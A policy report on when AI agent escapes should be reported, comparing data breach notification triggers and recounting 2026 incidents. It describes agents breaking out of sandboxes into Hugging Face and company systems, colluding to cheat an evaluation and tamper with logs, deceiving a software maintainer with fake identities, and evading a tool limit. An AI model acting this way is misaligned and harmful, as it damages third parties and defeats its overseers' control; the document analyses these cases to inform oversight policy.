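# When should an AI agent's escape be reported? Designing incident triggers from the evidence on data breach notification

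## What is a reporting trigger, and how can it fail?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, unlike a simple chatbot, which only answers questions. It consists of at least one AI model and software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it choose its next step. Developers test what their agents can do, including how well they break into computers, in a sandbox. This is a sealed-off environment, usually made of virtual machines, that should keep the agent away from anything real. An escape happens when an agent acts, without instruction, outside the environment or limits that its operator set. The operator is whichever organisation is running the agent at the time, whether its developer, an outside tester or a customer.

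OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models escaped in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations or websites, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. One of the targets was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the companies' researchers thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes had happened over the same months. Notification law determines whether a company must tell anyone outside it about such an escape, but legislators wrote most of that law for other kinds of events.

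A notification law requires an organisation to tell someone outside it when a particular kind of event has happened. The trigger is the part of the law that defines that kind of event. Laws on data breaches, meaning the loss or theft of personal information, provide the longest record of how different triggers work in practice.

### Where breach notification came from

On 5 April 2002 a hacker broke into a database at a California state data centre that held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll details of state employees. The state controller's office discovered the break-in on 7 May and disclosed it on 24 May, IT World Canada reported. About 260,000 people had gone seven weeks without a warning. A deputy controller said a police task force had advised against telling the public because publicity would hamper the investigation, the Associated Press reported in *Hearing set on hacked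 state computers; employee groups complain* (2002). Steve Peace, a state senator with a committee on privacy, promised a hearing.

Peace also wrote Senate Bill 1386, which became the first breach notification law in the United States. The break-in cannot have prompted the bill's introduction, although the law firm Littler links it directly to the act. The bill history in the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002) begins on 12 February, more than seven weeks before the hacker got in. The break-in, whose victims included state legislators, may well have shaped the final text, and it may help to explain the votes in August, 78–0 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on 25 September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003.

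Other states were slow to follow until 2005, when ChoicePoint, a company that traded in personal data, disclosed a large breach. Over half the states considered bills on breach notices or credit freezes that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Personal Data Security Breaches* (2005). Bingisser (2008), in *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting*, found that over half had passed a notification law after the ChoicePoint breach, most of them on California's model. By 2019 all fifty states had one, though more than forty of these laws did not require notice where harm was unlikely, according to *Seeking Solutions* (2019), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Hunton Andrews Kurth. In the European Union, the duty to notify at first applied mainly to telecoms providers, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extended it to nearly every organisation that handles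 personal data from May 2018.

### The parts of a notification law

Nearly all of these laws answer the same six questions. The table gives the answers from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) and the GDPR. The GDPR answers draw on Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* and on guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2023), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators.

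| Part of the law | California, 2002 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | State agencies, and anyone doing business in California, that own or license computerised personal data | The "controller", which decides why and how to use the data |
| Which event | An unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal data, or the organisation reasonably believes so | A security breach that leads to loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it |
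| Above what threshold | None beyond the event itself | For the regulator, any breach unless a risk to people is unlikely; for individuals, only a likely high risk |
| When the clock starts | On discovery, or on word from someone else; then "the most expedient time possible" | On becoming aware; then 72 hours to tell the regulator |
| To whom | Affected California residents | The regulator, and in serious cases the affected people |
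| With what content | No rule, only a list of permitted means of delivery | For individuals, the risks and the steps they can take |

The wording of a trigger can determine whether a law covers the event it was written to address. The California act, for example, might not have changed much in the case that made it famous. The act requires notice only when an organisation has reason to believe that someone acquired the data, and four days after the disclosure the authorities still did not know what information the hacker had taken, if any. The act also lets the police delay a notice while it would impede an investigation, and the controller's office gave that reason for its silence.

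The starting point of the clock matters more than it may seem. The Financial Stability Board, in *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), compared the rules under which banks report cyber incidents to financial authorities. Some clocks start when the incident occurs, some when the bank detects it, and some when the bank judges that the damage has passed a stated level. A 72-hour clock of the first sort would have run out on the California break-in on 8 April 2002, four weeks before anyone noticed it. Such a clock does give firms a reason to invest in detection, but very few authorities use one. (The Board calls these starting points "triggers" too. Here the word refers only to the choice of event.)

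Thresholds can be numbers or judgements. Under the EU payments rules that the Board describes, an incident counts as major whenever it affects more than 50,000 of a firm's payment customers, or more than a quarter of them. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority sets no figures. It gives examples and asks each bank to decide what is significant.

The Board advises authorities to limit the first report to when the firm detected the incident, its possible cause, its immediate effects, what the firm has done so far and whom to contact. Root-cause analysis can wait for a final report.

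### What a report is for

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should decide what a report is for before they debate its form, because the decisions it is meant to inform determine how quickly it must arrive and what it must contain. He cites US federal rules as evidence that governments have skipped this step. Twenty-two agencies require cyber incident reports, on thirteen different forms, and only three accept another agency's form. A report can serve at least four purposes, and these favor different reporting thresholds, so the choice of threshold also depends on the purpose.

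California's purpose was to let victims protect themselves. The legislature cited the Attorney General's view that victims of identity theft must act quickly to limit the damage. DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) points out that state breach laws still mostly have this aim, whereas most federal rules exist to inform regulators. Notifying victims is useful only if they face a real risk and can do something about it, which is a reason to set a fairly high threshold. People who receive many notices in a short time suffer what Bloomberg Law's *Improving Security Breach Notice Laws* (2015) calls "breach notice overdose" and stop reacting. Few of them even accept the free credit report that companies offer.

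A regulator that wants to respond to incidents needs to hear about more of them, and earlier. In the Financial Stability Board's survey, 96% of financial authorities used incident reports to understand or coordinate incidents across the whole sector, and 87% used them to help manage the impact on the firms concerned. Only 13% took part in the technical repair. Staff whose job is to sort reports can handle uncertain ones far better than the public can, so the threshold for telling a regulator can be lower. The GDPR uses "risk" as the test for notifying the regulator and "high risk" as the test for notifying individuals. This approach has limits, because most of the agencies that receive breach notices lack the staff and money to deal with them all, according to Bloomberg Law.

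If the aim is for other organisations to learn, the threshold should be lower still, because they can also learn from near misses, which are events that did not become incidents but could foreseeably have done so. The Hong Kong authority, for instance, generally expects banks to report attacks on their wholesale payment instructions whether or not the attacks succeed. These reports are less urgent and could arrive in batches every few months. However, they may not be used. In the same survey, 78% of authorities named finding gaps in their own rules as an objective of reporting, but the Board counted only 63% that used incident information to do so.

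The last purpose is to give the reporting organisation a reason to prevent the next event. *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (Schneier, 2007) quotes a study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which security chiefs said that notification duties had empowered them to introduce encryption, access controls and auditing, and that news of breaches elsewhere kept them alert. These are the impressions of people whose departments gained from the laws, so they are suggestive at best.

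To give organisations a reason to improve their security, a reporting trigger should depend on their precautions rather than their luck. Suppose two operators run equally insecure sandboxes, and one agent escapes onto an abandoned server while the other gets into a hospital's systems. A law that requires reports only of harm would expose the second operator but give the first no reason to fix its sandbox. California's breach notification act handled this well for data by covering only unencrypted information, so a company that had encrypted its files did not have to notify anyone.

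### Recall and precision

A trigger can fail by missing events that someone needed to know about, or by bringing in so many reports that the important ones get lost. Two statistical measures, recall and precision, distinguish these failures. Recall is the share of events worth knowing about that the trigger makes reportable, and precision is the share of reports received that are worth knowing about.

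Suppose AI agents in a country do 200 unexpected things in a year, and 20 of them are worth knowing about. A narrow trigger produces 5 reports, of which 4 matter. Its precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%, but its recall is only 4 out of 20, or 20%. A broad trigger produces 90 reports, of which 18 matter, so recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 20%. If nervous operators under the broad trigger also report 90 trivial events that the law does not cover, which is called over-notification, precision halves to 10% and recall stays the same.

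Which trigger is better depends on who receives the reports. A regulator with ten analysts might be willing to read 90 reports to find 18 events worth knowing about, and would be badly served by a law that left 16 of the 20 unreported. Which events are worth knowing about also depends on the reader. If only 5 of the 20 events involved a victim who could still do something, at most 5 of 90 notices sent to victims would be useful.

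A regulator can see a trigger's poor precision in the reports it receives, but nobody can easily count the events that went unreported. Complaints about a reporting law will therefore probably be more about too many reports than too few, whichever problem is actually larger.

When an authority asks firms to report "material" incidents without defining the term, the Financial Stability Board expects some to report too much, some too little and some too late, though it adds that a long list of criteria also makes reporting harder. Some respondents to the Board's consultation preferred thresholds based on materiality to a duty to report that begins on discovery, while others said such thresholds were difficult to use (Financial Stability Board, 2023). Tests based on harm are also weak, according to Bloomberg Law, because the organisation that suffered the breach has to judge how serious it is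 and may lack the skill or the incentive to judge well. Some breaches look minor at first and turn out years later to have been serious.

A reporting trigger fails if nobody notices the event, however the trigger is worded. Security experts told Johnson's publication that the sandboxes of summer 2026 lacked both proper technical controls and outside monitoring, so some escapes may go unnoticed and unreported under any trigger.

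### Four candidate triggers for escapes

The closest thing to an official definition of an escape comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026). It gives voluntary advice to organisations that train or test advanced agents, and was written by three US agencies, the standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). It defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the agencies write where most people write AI.) "Uninstructed" rules out cases in which an attacker steered the agent, for example by planting commands in text that it would read. The event need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the organisation.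 An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts an outsider without permission also qualifies.

The agencies treat coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as three separate practices, which fits the different purposes described above. A binding law would still have to specify which event triggers a report. Two of the four main candidates depend on who owns the system or who set the limits. Below, "third party" means a person or organisation that is neither the operator nor the developer and did not agree to the agent's action.

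- A harm-based trigger requires a report only if a stated harm, such as injury or financial loss, has happened or is likely.
- A capability-based trigger requires a report when a model shows a stated dangerous ability, even if it has only shown it in a test.
- A third-party-access trigger requires a report when an agent enters or alters a third party's system without permission.
- A control-breach trigger requires a report when an agent defeats limits that its operator imposed, whoever is affected.

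The agencies' definition is closest to the control-breach trigger, but the word "significant" narrows it, and the agencies leave how to score severity to future work.

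## What did the agents that escaped in 2026 do, and how did outsiders learn of it?

Eight cases from 2026 are useful for testing the four triggers. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and then, in a separate episode, into OpenAI's own research computers. Another OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, entered the systems of three companies, and Google's Gemini did the same while an outside lab was testing it. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project. In two milder cases, Claude filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

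The table gives dates and delays for six of these cases. The first four rows draw on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a September follow-up by Anthropic, and UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The last two draw on Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

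| Case | Limit crossed | Whose systems | Known harm | Who noticed, and when | When the affected party learned the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face, 11–13 July | A sandbox with no internet access | Hugging Face, plus customers of two other services | Theft of credentials, private code and some internal data | Hugging Face, within five days; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 20 July, nine days after the break-in began |
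| OpenAI agents on OpenAI's research computers, 19 July | The wall between the sandbox and internal systems | OpenAI | Agents read internal secrets; OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster of machines | OpenAI's monitoring, the same day | No outside party affected |
| Claude in three companies, from April | Tests meant to run offline, with the connection left open by mistake | Three companies | Theft of credentials and user data; deleted records | Anthropic, on 24 July, about three months after the earliest case | Notices went out on 27 July |
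| AISI test, 25–28 July | The intended scope of a test with open internet access | GitHub, its users and an open-source project | None found | AISI's monitoring, within three days | Before AISI published on 4 August |
| Claude's visa applications, May and August | Forms that the agent should not have submitted | US State Department | None found | Anthropic, by 9 October | By 9 October |
| Claude's police tip, 18 July | Instructions that barred destructive submissions but not forms in general | Philadelphia police | None found | Anthropic, by 7 October | 7 October, 81 days later |

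Only the first two rows fit the usual picture of an escape, in which an agent breaks through a barrier. In the other four, the way out was already open, and the agent overstepped an instruction or the evident scope of its task. The Gemini and AISI cases were the only ones in which an outside tester was running the model, so the tester was better placed to spot the problem than the organisation that had trained the model.

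### Hugging Face and OpenAI's own computers

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in a sandbox that could reach an internal server for software packages but not the internet. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through that server. Several inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. From 11 to 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also used an account belonging to a customer of a second company and took over another customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud provider.

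Hugging Face noticed first, and on 16 July it disclosed a breach that had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's security staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents that day and told the public on 21 July.

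OpenAI had received several warnings before the break-in, although the nine days from break-in to notice looks fairly quick. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. The same day, agents in an unrelated test used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on its platform, although OpenAI found no link between this and the July attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package server. OpenAI rebuilt it, told its developer, JFrog, about the flaw, and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

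These were near misses for Hugging Face, and OpenAI had weeks to report the first of them. A report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had much of the information and carried on. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also wrote that the leaders handling incidents had not grasped in early July how much the agents were communicating with one another.

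The break-in of 19 July affected only OpenAI. In one test, agents took control of the machine their sandbox ran on and moved on to connected systems. In another, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Agents also opened connections that may have exposed part of the research network to the internet. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

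That alert also led OpenAI to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack. Its staff found the stolen credentials while investigating an intrusion into their own systems. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because of an event that by itself had no outside victim.

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises their findings, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

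The investigation had narrow terms. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the copy of their report's opening in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That window excludes the warnings of May and June and the entire 19 July case. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, gets. The commenter suggested that the law should require this access for incidents above a set severity if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

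### Claude in three companies, and then a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar events, starting two days later, on 23 July. It went through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. In all six, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments.

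Four of the runs attacked the same company, which shared its name with the fictional target. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public registry for the Python programming language. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

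Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In a letter released by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress pointed out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its systems would ever have caught it. They also complained that Anthropic had not provided information they had asked for.

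The search had also missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January and went unnoticed for roughly seven months. Staff found it in August, in a further set of tests that had been connected to the internet, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

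Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. By September it thought that this reasoning was biased and that the models had been reckless. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

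The account of the harm also changed. The July post described access to a database with several hundred rows of production data, while the September post reported that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The first post was enough to warn the victims, but a regulator relying on it alone would have understood the cause poorly and the damage only in part. This supports the Financial Stability Board's advice to leave root-cause analysis for a later report.

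### The British test

UK AISI gave seven models a security challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

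AISI declared one security incident and wrote that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from a single line of activity by one agent. A law that required a report for each run would have produced ten reports from the same four days, or 19 if it required one for each action. Any estimate of how much work a trigger would create therefore depends heavily on what the trigger counts.

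The most serious run involved a public software project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. The agent proposed a malicious change to the project, then created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. After someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. Outsiders therefore saw that something was wrong, but they probably could not tell that a government test was behind it.

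On the morning of 28 July, general monitoring alerted AISI's security team to data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and told GitHub before it published. AISI acknowledged that monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

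It stressed that the agents never broke out of the sandbox, which still separated them from AISI's other systems. That is correct in the narrow sense, but it matters less under the broader definition of an escape used here, because the agents went well outside the task. However, the limit they crossed was largely implicit, since AISI had not told them which uses of the internet were off limits. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution.

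In October UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) again concluded that the incident had caused no real-world harm. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes experiments in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but less often. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, an operator deciding whether to report an escape could dismiss almost any of these cases by saying that the model thought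 it was only an exercise.

### Visa forms and a police tip

The two remaining cases involved no hacking. One Claude agent submitted a visa application through the State Department's website in May, and agents submitted 19 more in August. The practice versions of the site had failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), and the agents should have stopped before submitting the forms. The applications were incomplete, and the government had processed none of them when the error came to light.

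The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic had told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page dealt with an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. According to passages from the company's report in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The agent therefore crossed a limit only if a false murder tip counts as "destructive".

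The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic judged that this and the other cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and, in a statement quoted by Fortune, reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve grieving families. An operator and the affected organisation can disagree about whether an event was trivial, and here the operator alone decided when the police would hear of it.

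### Who noticed, and how late

Six cases are too few for statistics, but incidents came to light sooner when monitoring or a victim detected them. Monitoring caught the 19 July break-in within hours and the AISI agents within three days, and Hugging Face noticed its intruders within five days. The other incidents stayed hidden until Anthropic reviewed its records, about three months after the April incident and seven months after the January one.

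Once an operator knew, it usually told the victim quickly. OpenAI did so less than a day after making the connection, Anthropic took three days to notify the first three companies, and AISI took no more than a week. The interval is unknown for the visa forms and the police tip. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone had noticed.

It is less clear when governments learned of these incidents. AISI, which is part of the government, briefed the cyber security centre on the day of discovery, and Anthropic had briefed the White House on the visa and police cases by 9 October. Anthropic mentioned no report to any authority in its July post. OpenAI described its dealings with Hugging Face, JFrog and outside advisers in its account of its initial response, but also mentioned no government.

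The measurable harm was small for intrusions of this kind. The agents stole credentials, code and data and deleted some records, but their operators did not mention any injuries or give a figure for any financial loss. Most of this evidence comes from those operators, though, and victims that have not noticed a break-in cannot contradict them.

All six cases also arose in tests or similar exercises, and in the four most serious ones the operators had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. Customers' agents may escape too. The six cases probably over-represent the escapes that are easiest to find, because developers keep transcripts of their tests and can search millions of them, whereas an ordinary business that runs an agent may keep few records and have nobody to read them.

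The public learned about these events largely from what the companies chose to release, mostly without a clear legal duty to release anything. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine. Anthropic began to search only after a competitor's disclosure, and in October it left out the names of the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it to.

That discretion has since narrowed somewhat in the United States. The visa and police cases prompted the White House to demand incident reporting and corrective action, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026). The demand came from a task force that President Trump had created on 4 October. Cross reported that the task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional". Read literally, "unauthorised agent behaviour"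 covers the theft of Hugging Face's code. It also covers another item in Anthropic's October report, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around a limit in its own web tool.

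## How have breach laws drawn the line, and how many reports did each version bring in?

The White House's demand for reports of "unauthorised agent behaviour" has no threshold. Breach laws began with a similarly broad idea, that someone had obtained personal data they were not entitled to, and legislators have narrowed and widened it for more than twenty years. Regulators have counted the resulting reports, although the laws' wording is only one of several things that affected the counts.

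### The main wordings

*Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (Hayes, 2020) compares the laws of all fifty US states and the District of Columbia as they stood at the end of 2018. Fifty of the 51 laws treat unauthorised acquisition of data as a breach, and 15 of those also cover unauthorised access. New Jersey's law covers only access. The distinction can decide whether an incident counts as a breach. A hacker who reads customer records on screen without copying them has accessed the data but arguably not acquired it. Data can also be acquired without being accessed, as when someone steals a backup disk and never plugs it in. Only Alabama, New York and Vermont give companies guidance on how to tell whether data has been acquired.

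Most US laws cover only certain kinds of data, usually a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or the details needed to get into a financial account. A list like this is easy to apply, because a company can check whether a stolen file held Social Security numbers without guessing what the thief will do with them. But lists go out of date, and by mid-2015 California had added medical information, insurance information and online logins to its original list, according to Bloomberg Law. The GDPR and South Korea's privacy laws avoid this problem by covering any personal data, but they also cover a great deal of data that is of no use to identity thieves.

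Many states also excuse a report when harm is unlikely. Hayes found only nine laws that seem to require a report whenever a breach includes listed data. The rest also consider the likely consequences, but their tests vary widely. Thirteen laws refer to identity theft or similar fraud, eighteen to a risk of harm and fourteen to a risk of misuse, with some overlap. Alabama requires a risk of "substantial" harm and South Carolina a "material" one, while Arizona and Iowa consider only financial harm. In nearly all of these states, the company that lost the data decides whether the test is met, and only eleven states require it to keep a record when it decides that no notice is due. In the other states, a regulator who suspects that a company misused the exemption may have no record to check.

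A law's wording also determines whether an organisation must report a breach when it can't tell how serious the breach is. Until 2013, US hospitals and health insurers had to notify patients only if a breach posed a significant risk of harm. Since then, they have had to notify them unless they can show a low probability that the data was compromised. According to Bloomberg Law, they must consider at least four factors: how sensitive the data was, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. The GDPR similarly requires a report unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under both rules, an organisation that doesn't know how serious a breach is must report it. Canada's law requires notice only where it is reasonable to believe that a breach creates "a real risk of significant harm", which gives an uncertain organisation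 a much stronger case for not reporting.

### One lost laptop

Suppose an employee leaves a laptop on a train and nobody hands it in. It holds the names and national identity numbers of 500 customers, and the company has another copy of the data. The table shows whether the company would have to report the loss in three versions of this story. Each row covers only one feature of a law's wording, but real statutes usually combine several.

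| Rule | Encrypted, password safe | Encrypted, password taped to the lid | Unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acquired unencrypted data (California, 2002) | No | No, read literally | Yes, if the company reasonably believes that someone has the data |
| The same, but a stolen key cancels the exemption for encryption (27 states by 2018) | No | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Someone accessed the data | No | Only if someone opened the files | Only if someone opened the files |
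| Acquisition, with a risk-of-harm exemption | No | Depends on the company's own assessment | Depends on the company's own assessment |
| Serious consequences, or a considerable chance of them (Netherlands, 2016) | No | Probably | Probably |
| Any breach unless a risk is unlikely (GDPR, report to the regulator) | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the rules generally requires a company to report the loss of a well-encrypted laptop, but two qualifications apply under the GDPR. The company must still document the loss, as it must every breach, according to the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. And if the laptop held a clinic's only copy of its patients' records, the clinic would have to report the loss despite the encryption, because losing the records could endanger patients.

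The middle column shows a drafting gap. Under a literal reading, California's original act would not have required the company to give notice, even though the password was on the lid. According to Hayes, 27 states, including California, had closed this gap by 2018.

A missing unencrypted laptop is the most disputed case. Bloomberg Law gives the example of a personnel manager whose laptop disappears from her parked car. The thief may only want to sell the machine, but the buyer may find Social Security numbers on it and sell those too. A company with a risk-of-harm exemption could argue in good faith for or against reporting the loss, as could a hospital before 2013. Under the present health rule, a hospital would have to show that nobody was likely to have viewed the files to avoid reporting, which is very hard if the laptop was never recovered.

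None of this matters if the data falls outside a law's list of covered types. If the laptop had held only names, home addresses and shopping histories, which the usual American list leaves out, the company would have nothing to report in most states, however careless it had been. Under the GDPR it would still have to consider the risk.

### The Dutch counts

The Dutch figures are the most useful because one regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received reports under two different triggers in quick succession. From 1 January 2016, organisations had to report a breach within 72 hours if it had serious adverse consequences for the protection of personal data, or a considerable chance of them. The regulator's 2015 guidance, *De meldplicht datalekken in de Wet bescherming persoonsgegevens (Wbp)*, shortened this to a "serious" data leak. The GDPR's broader test replaced this one on 25 May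 2018.

The counts for 2016 and 2017 below come from Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, and the count for 2018 comes from the regulator's report on that year. The last two counts come from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026).

| Year | Trigger in force | Reports | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Serious consequences | 5,849 | First year |
| 2017 | Serious consequences | 10,009 | +71% |
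| 2018 | Serious consequences, then the GDPR from 25 May | 20,881 | +109% |
| 2024 | GDPR | 37,839 | |
| 2025 | GDPR | 39,407 | +4% |

When the Dutch government proposed the law, it expected 66,000 reports a year, as the state secretary for justice reminded parliament in *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2017). The first year brought in less than a tenth of that. After nine months the regulator had received 3,400 reports, although an estimated 135,000 organisations handled personal data, and its vice-chair said on the radio that the number was not yet overwhelming, according to Computable's *Meldplicht datalekken de stand van zaken* (2016). Even in 2025, after nearly a decade of growth and under a broader trigger, Dutch organisations sent in far fewer reports than the government had predicted for the narrower one, which gives some reason to doubt forecasts of very high numbers.

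The GDPR's wording may explain only part of the doubling in 2018, because reports had already risen by 71% in 2017, when the wording had not changed. The state secretary linked the early growth partly to the regulator's publicity and to rising awareness of the duty, and the regulator's chair gave a similar explanation for 2017. As a rough comparison, if reports had grown by another 71% in 2018, there would have been about 17,100, and if they had grown by the same number as in 2017, about 14,200. The actual count was 22% above the first figure and 47% above the second. The GDPR applied for only seven months of that year, so its effect over a full year could have been larger. But it also brought heavy publicity and fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for failing to notify, and this calculation cannot separate their effects from that of the wording.

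Personal data sent to the wrong recipient, such as a letter in the wrong envelope, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the increase in reports between 2017 and 2018. Such breaches made up 47% of reports in 2017, according to Computable, and 63% in 2018, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Their number rose from about 4,700 to about 13,200, while reports of everything else rose by less than half. This is what one would expect if the new wording had lowered the bar from serious breaches to ordinary ones. Publicity could also explain some of the change, since people who have never heard of the law are more likely to recognise a hack as a breach than a misaddressed letter.

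Cyberattacks caused only 2,428 of the 39,407 breaches that Dutch organisations reported in 2025, or about 6%, but they may explain much of the latest increase. Reports of attackers taking over accounts, usually after phishing, rose by 1,135 that year, from 607 to 1,742, while total reports rose by 1,568.

Even that small increase may not be reliable, because the regulator has published different totals for the same year. Another of its papers gives more than 44,000 reports for 2025, about 12% above the figure in its annual report. The published counts for 2016 range from "nearly 5,500" to 5,849. Discrepancies of this size could explain a change of a few per cent, but not a doubling.

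### The same wording in different countries

Reporting rates differ substantially between countries with the same legal wording, which suggests that wording does not largely determine the number of reports. *Information availability and data breaches* (Bisogni, 2020) uses a survey by the law firm DLA Piper to compare reporting across Europe after the GDPR took effect. All the countries below had the same trigger.

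| Country | Breach reports per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 147 |
| Ireland | 133 |
| Germany | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 18 |
| France | 3.2 |
| Italy | 2.1 |
| Greece | 1.5 |

The Dutch reporting rate was nearly a hundred times the Greek one. Dutch organisations may make somewhat more mistakes, such as misaddressing letters, but surely not enough to explain a gap that large. The Netherlands had run its own reporting duty for two years before the GDPR, so organisations had had time to get used to reporting. Greater digitalisation and a more active regulator probably also raised the Dutch rate.

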